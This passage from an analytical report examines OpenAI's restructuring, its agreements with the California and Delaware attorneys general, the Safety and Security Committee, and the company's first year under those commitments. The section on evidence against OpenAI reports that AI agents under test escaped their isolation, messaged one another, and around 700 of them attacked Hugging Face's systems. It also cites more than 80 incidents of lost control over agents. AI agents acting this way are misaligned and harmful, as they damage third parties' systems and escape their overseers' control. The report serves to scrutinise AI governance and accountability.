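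| Ownership of AGI | Reserved for the nonprofit and outside Microsoft's rights | No provision | No separate right for the nonprofit; within Microsoft's rights |
| Stop-and-assist promise | Part of the Charter, which had priority over profit | No commitment | The company must publish the Charter, but its certificate does not contain the promise |

### Safety and security decisions

Much of what survived is in agreements that OpenAI reached with the attorneys general of California and Delaware, who made about 20 demands before agreeing not to object. Bonta, California's attorney general, said in *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI’s Recapitalization Plan* (2025) that he had investigated OpenAI's plans for a year and a half and secured concessions to ensure that "safety will be prioritized".

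The most important demand is in the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) with OpenAI, which requires the company's directors to "consider only the Mission" on safety and security issues, not shareholders' financial interests or any other interest. OpenAI had to put this rule in the company's certificate of incorporation, which anyone can read, but it never published the full agreement behind the 2019 clause.

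Within its scope, the rule is stricter than the priority clause. The clause required the general partner to rank the mission above profit but still let it take profit into account. Under the rule, a director deciding whether to delay a dangerous model may not consider the shareholders' losses at all. But a director who accepts OpenAI's argument that its mission depends on expensive frontier research can still oppose a delay on the grounds that lost revenue would harm the mission.

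The mission no longer takes priority outside safety and security. OpenAI began showing advertisements in ChatGPT in February 2026, although Altman had earlier called advertising an undesirable last resort, according to *OpenAI заработала рекордные $10 млрд за квартал* (2026), a Russian summary of financial reporting on the company. By August the advertising business was on course for $1 billion a year. Under the 2019 terms, a board that thought advertising made ChatGPT worse for the public would have had to put that concern ahead of the revenue. Today's directors may balance the two, unless advertising raises a safety question. *Not For Private Gain* lists lobbying as another area where OpenAI's commercial interests and its mission could conflict.

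OpenAI has not published what it counts as a safety or security issue. Releasing a model that helps people build weapons clearly qualifies, but doubling the company's spending on training might not, even though it would bring more dangerous models sooner.

The Safety and Security Committee, a committee of the nonprofit's board, holds most of the power to enforce the rule. It can halt a release even when the model meets OpenAI's own risk thresholds. Its chair, Zico Kolter, cannot sit on the company's board. The company must give the nonprofit, free of charge, the staff and resources it reasonably needs for its mission. If they disagree about what is reasonable, the nonprofit's board decides.

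Bonta also obtained regular information about OpenAI, which state officials had lacked under the 2019 structure. OpenAI's senior executives must be available to meet his office every quarter, and a San Francisco court can settle disputes about the agreement. He is now more likely to hear about the decisions his authority covers, although it covers fewer than before.

The promises about nonprofit control and the Charter are weaker than they look. The nonprofit keeps control only while it holds its special Class N shares, and its board may give them up. OpenAI must give the attorney general 21 days' notice before the nonprofit agrees to a change of control, which leaves time to go to court but gives the attorney general no veto. OpenAI must also publish the Charter as a description of the principles the company will use. A lawyer in the Delaware attorney general's office called this "one of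 the key concessions". Not For Private Gain replied that the stop-and-assist promise would have to be in the company's certificate to be legally binding.

### The first year under the conditions

In September 2026 Not For Private Gain reviewed 20 commitments and found that OpenAI had met five. It presumed that OpenAI had met eight more, mostly because nothing public suggested otherwise. It judged three potentially broken and one partly met, and could not yet judge the other three. The group had campaigned against the restructuring, so its 13 favourable or presumed-favourable verdicts carry some weight.

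The best evidence in OpenAI's favor is Kolter's testimony at the Musk trial. He said that his committee had twice formally asked OpenAI to delay models, had caused other delays by asking for more information, and had met no resistance. Earlier arguments about OpenAI lacked an example like this, of the people responsible for the mission holding up a product. Kolter did not give dates or reasons, so it is unclear how much revenue OpenAI gave up or whether the delays came before the recapitalization.

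The best evidence against OpenAI comes from July 2026, when AI agents it was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. About 1,200 agents that should have been isolated from one another had found a way to exchange messages, and around 700 joined the attack. OpenAI's staff had linked suspicious activity to the tests on 27 June but advised that stopping them "was not required". On 4 July the agents crashed an internal server. OpenAI repaired it and resumed its cybersecurity tests three days later.

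Not For Private Gain listed the mission-only rule as potentially broken because of incidents like this one. The staff made serious mistakes, but a breach is unproven because the rule governs what directors consider, and nobody has shown that the directors knew about the warnings or weighed them against money. If the committee did not know about the warnings, it could not use its power to stop a test. The directors who dismissed Altman in 2023 had complained of much the same problem.

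OpenAI then announced in August that many training and evaluation runs for Astra, its next major model, would stay paused until they met stricter security requirements. It also promised to update the framework it uses to decide whether a model is safe to release. Not For Private Gain credited OpenAI for both steps, but objected that the framework should have contained safeguards for a model as dangerous as Astra before OpenAI built one.

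The committee may also be short of staff. Its members are part-time directors, and Not For Private Gain found no public sign that the Foundation employed anyone to support its oversight of the company. The Foundation had no chief executive either. Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, testified that the company "ensures safety" and described the nonprofit as a "grantmaking organization". His description fits the December 2024 plan better than the agreement OpenAI signed.

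The agreement required the Foundation to add a second director who does not serve on the company's board. The Foundation appointed Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, on 9 September 2026, about six weeks before the deadline. *OpenAI Report Card*, a critical assessment of the agreement's first year, noted that nine of the Foundation's 11 directors still served on both boards. Before Christiano joined, Not For Private Gain counted six of the ten directors as having commercial ties to OpenAI or its market.

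*OpenAI Report Card* also highlighted a $20 billion contract OpenAI signed with the chip company Cerebras about two months after the agreement. Altman, Brockman and D'Angelo all held personal stakes in Cerebras. The 2019 voting rule would not have covered a stake in a supplier either, so this weakness is not new. OpenAI must now have a conflict of interest policy, but it has not published the details.

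The two assessments seem to disagree about the mission, probably because they refer to different texts. *OpenAI Report Card* accuses OpenAI of removing safety from the mission, while Not For Private Gain found it unchanged since the restructuring. OpenAI dropped the word "safely" from the mission statement in its tax filings, whereas the agreement protects the purpose stated in the nonprofit's certificate, which did not contain that word in 2020.

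In May 2026 EyesOnOpenAI (2026), a coalition of more than 50 labour, philanthropic and civic organisations, asked Bonta to revisit the agreement because of evidence emerging at the trial. On 16 November he sued the OpenAI Foundation and the company over the Hugging Face attack. According to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026), he alleged that OpenAI had told investigators about more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing but disclosed only 27 publicly. He blamed a culture that "prioritizes growth and rapid model development over safety and accountability".

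OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri responded that the company had made an "extensive and transparent effort" to address the problem since the attack. He said that every major AI laboratory had identified the same challenge and that the lawsuit appeared to single OpenAI out, according to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*.

Bonta alleges conduct close to what the priority clause was meant to prevent, but he sued under California's unfair competition and public nuisance laws. Neither law is specific to charities, so he could have made the same claims against a company that had never promised to put a mission first. The case may therefore end without a court deciding what the mission-only rule requires.

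### What OpenAI will tell its next investors

OpenAI announced in June 2026 that it had filed paperwork to sell shares to the public, as Bonifacic reported in *OpenAI files SEC paperwork to go public* (2026). It has since postponed the sale until 2027. A company that goes public has to describe the main risks of buying its shares in a prospectus. OpenAI's would show whether any of the 2019 notice survives, but no public version has appeared.

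The donation warning would be odd for uncapped shares that anyone can buy through a broker. The older warning about priorities would still be partly true, because the nonprofit can halt a profitable product and the shareholders cannot overrule it. EyesOnOpenAI asked the US Securities and Exchange Commission to make OpenAI fully disclose such risks, according to 中财网's *OpenAI IPO治理风险巨大 投资者警惕非营利控制* (2026). Not For Private Gain wants OpenAI to confirm that the Class N powers and the committee's rights will continue after the share sale.

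### Which changes the money explains

The removal of the cap is the clearest case of investors changing the terms. OpenAI said investors needed conventional equity, and those in two successive rounds could withdraw or withhold billions of dollars if it did not restructure.

Money explains much less about the attempt to end nonprofit control. In March 2026, investors provided $122 billion, more than 18 times what OpenAI had raised in October 2024, even though the nonprofit appointed every director and could halt a release. Altman had also raised the idea of ending nonprofit control with Microsoft in February 2022, before the conditional rounds. This suggests that OpenAI's management wanted more freedom than its investors required. However, the 2024 investors may have wanted the nonprofit gone, and by 2026 OpenAI may have become valuable enough for them to accept it.

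The effect of competition is hard to separate from what investors wanted, because they could invest in rivals that offered ordinary shares. But competition does not determine how much OpenAI spends, and part of its dependence on investors comes from its own plans. In the third quarter of 2026, OpenAI had an operating loss of $10.9 billion on revenue of $10 billion, according to *OpenAI заработала рекордные $10 млрд за квартал*. Anthropic, which competes for the same customers and researchers, lost $567 million on revenue of almost $17 billion. The two companies count some sales differently, which affects the revenue comparison more than the loss comparison. OpenAI lost more in those three months than it had raised in the October 2024 round.

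The attorneys general showed that OpenAI could raise money without giving up everything that its December 2024 plan would have dropped. That plan is the best guide to what OpenAI would have done without them, and it included no nonprofit control, no mission-only rule and no commitment to the Charter. The attorneys general may not deserve all the credit for preserving nonprofit control. In February 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI was considering special voting powers for the nonprofit to help resist a takeover bid from Musk. Such powers also protect the existing directors, who served on both boards, so management had its own reason to keep the nonprofit in control.

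The officials did much less about the financial terms. Bonta's agreement rests on the recapitalization being "fair or reasonable from a financial point of view" to the nonprofit, and sets no limit on what investors can earn. He and his Delaware counterpart, Kathleen Jennings, preserved powers that investors proved willing to accept, but not the cap on returns. Investors had made OpenAI choose between keeping the cap and receiving their money.
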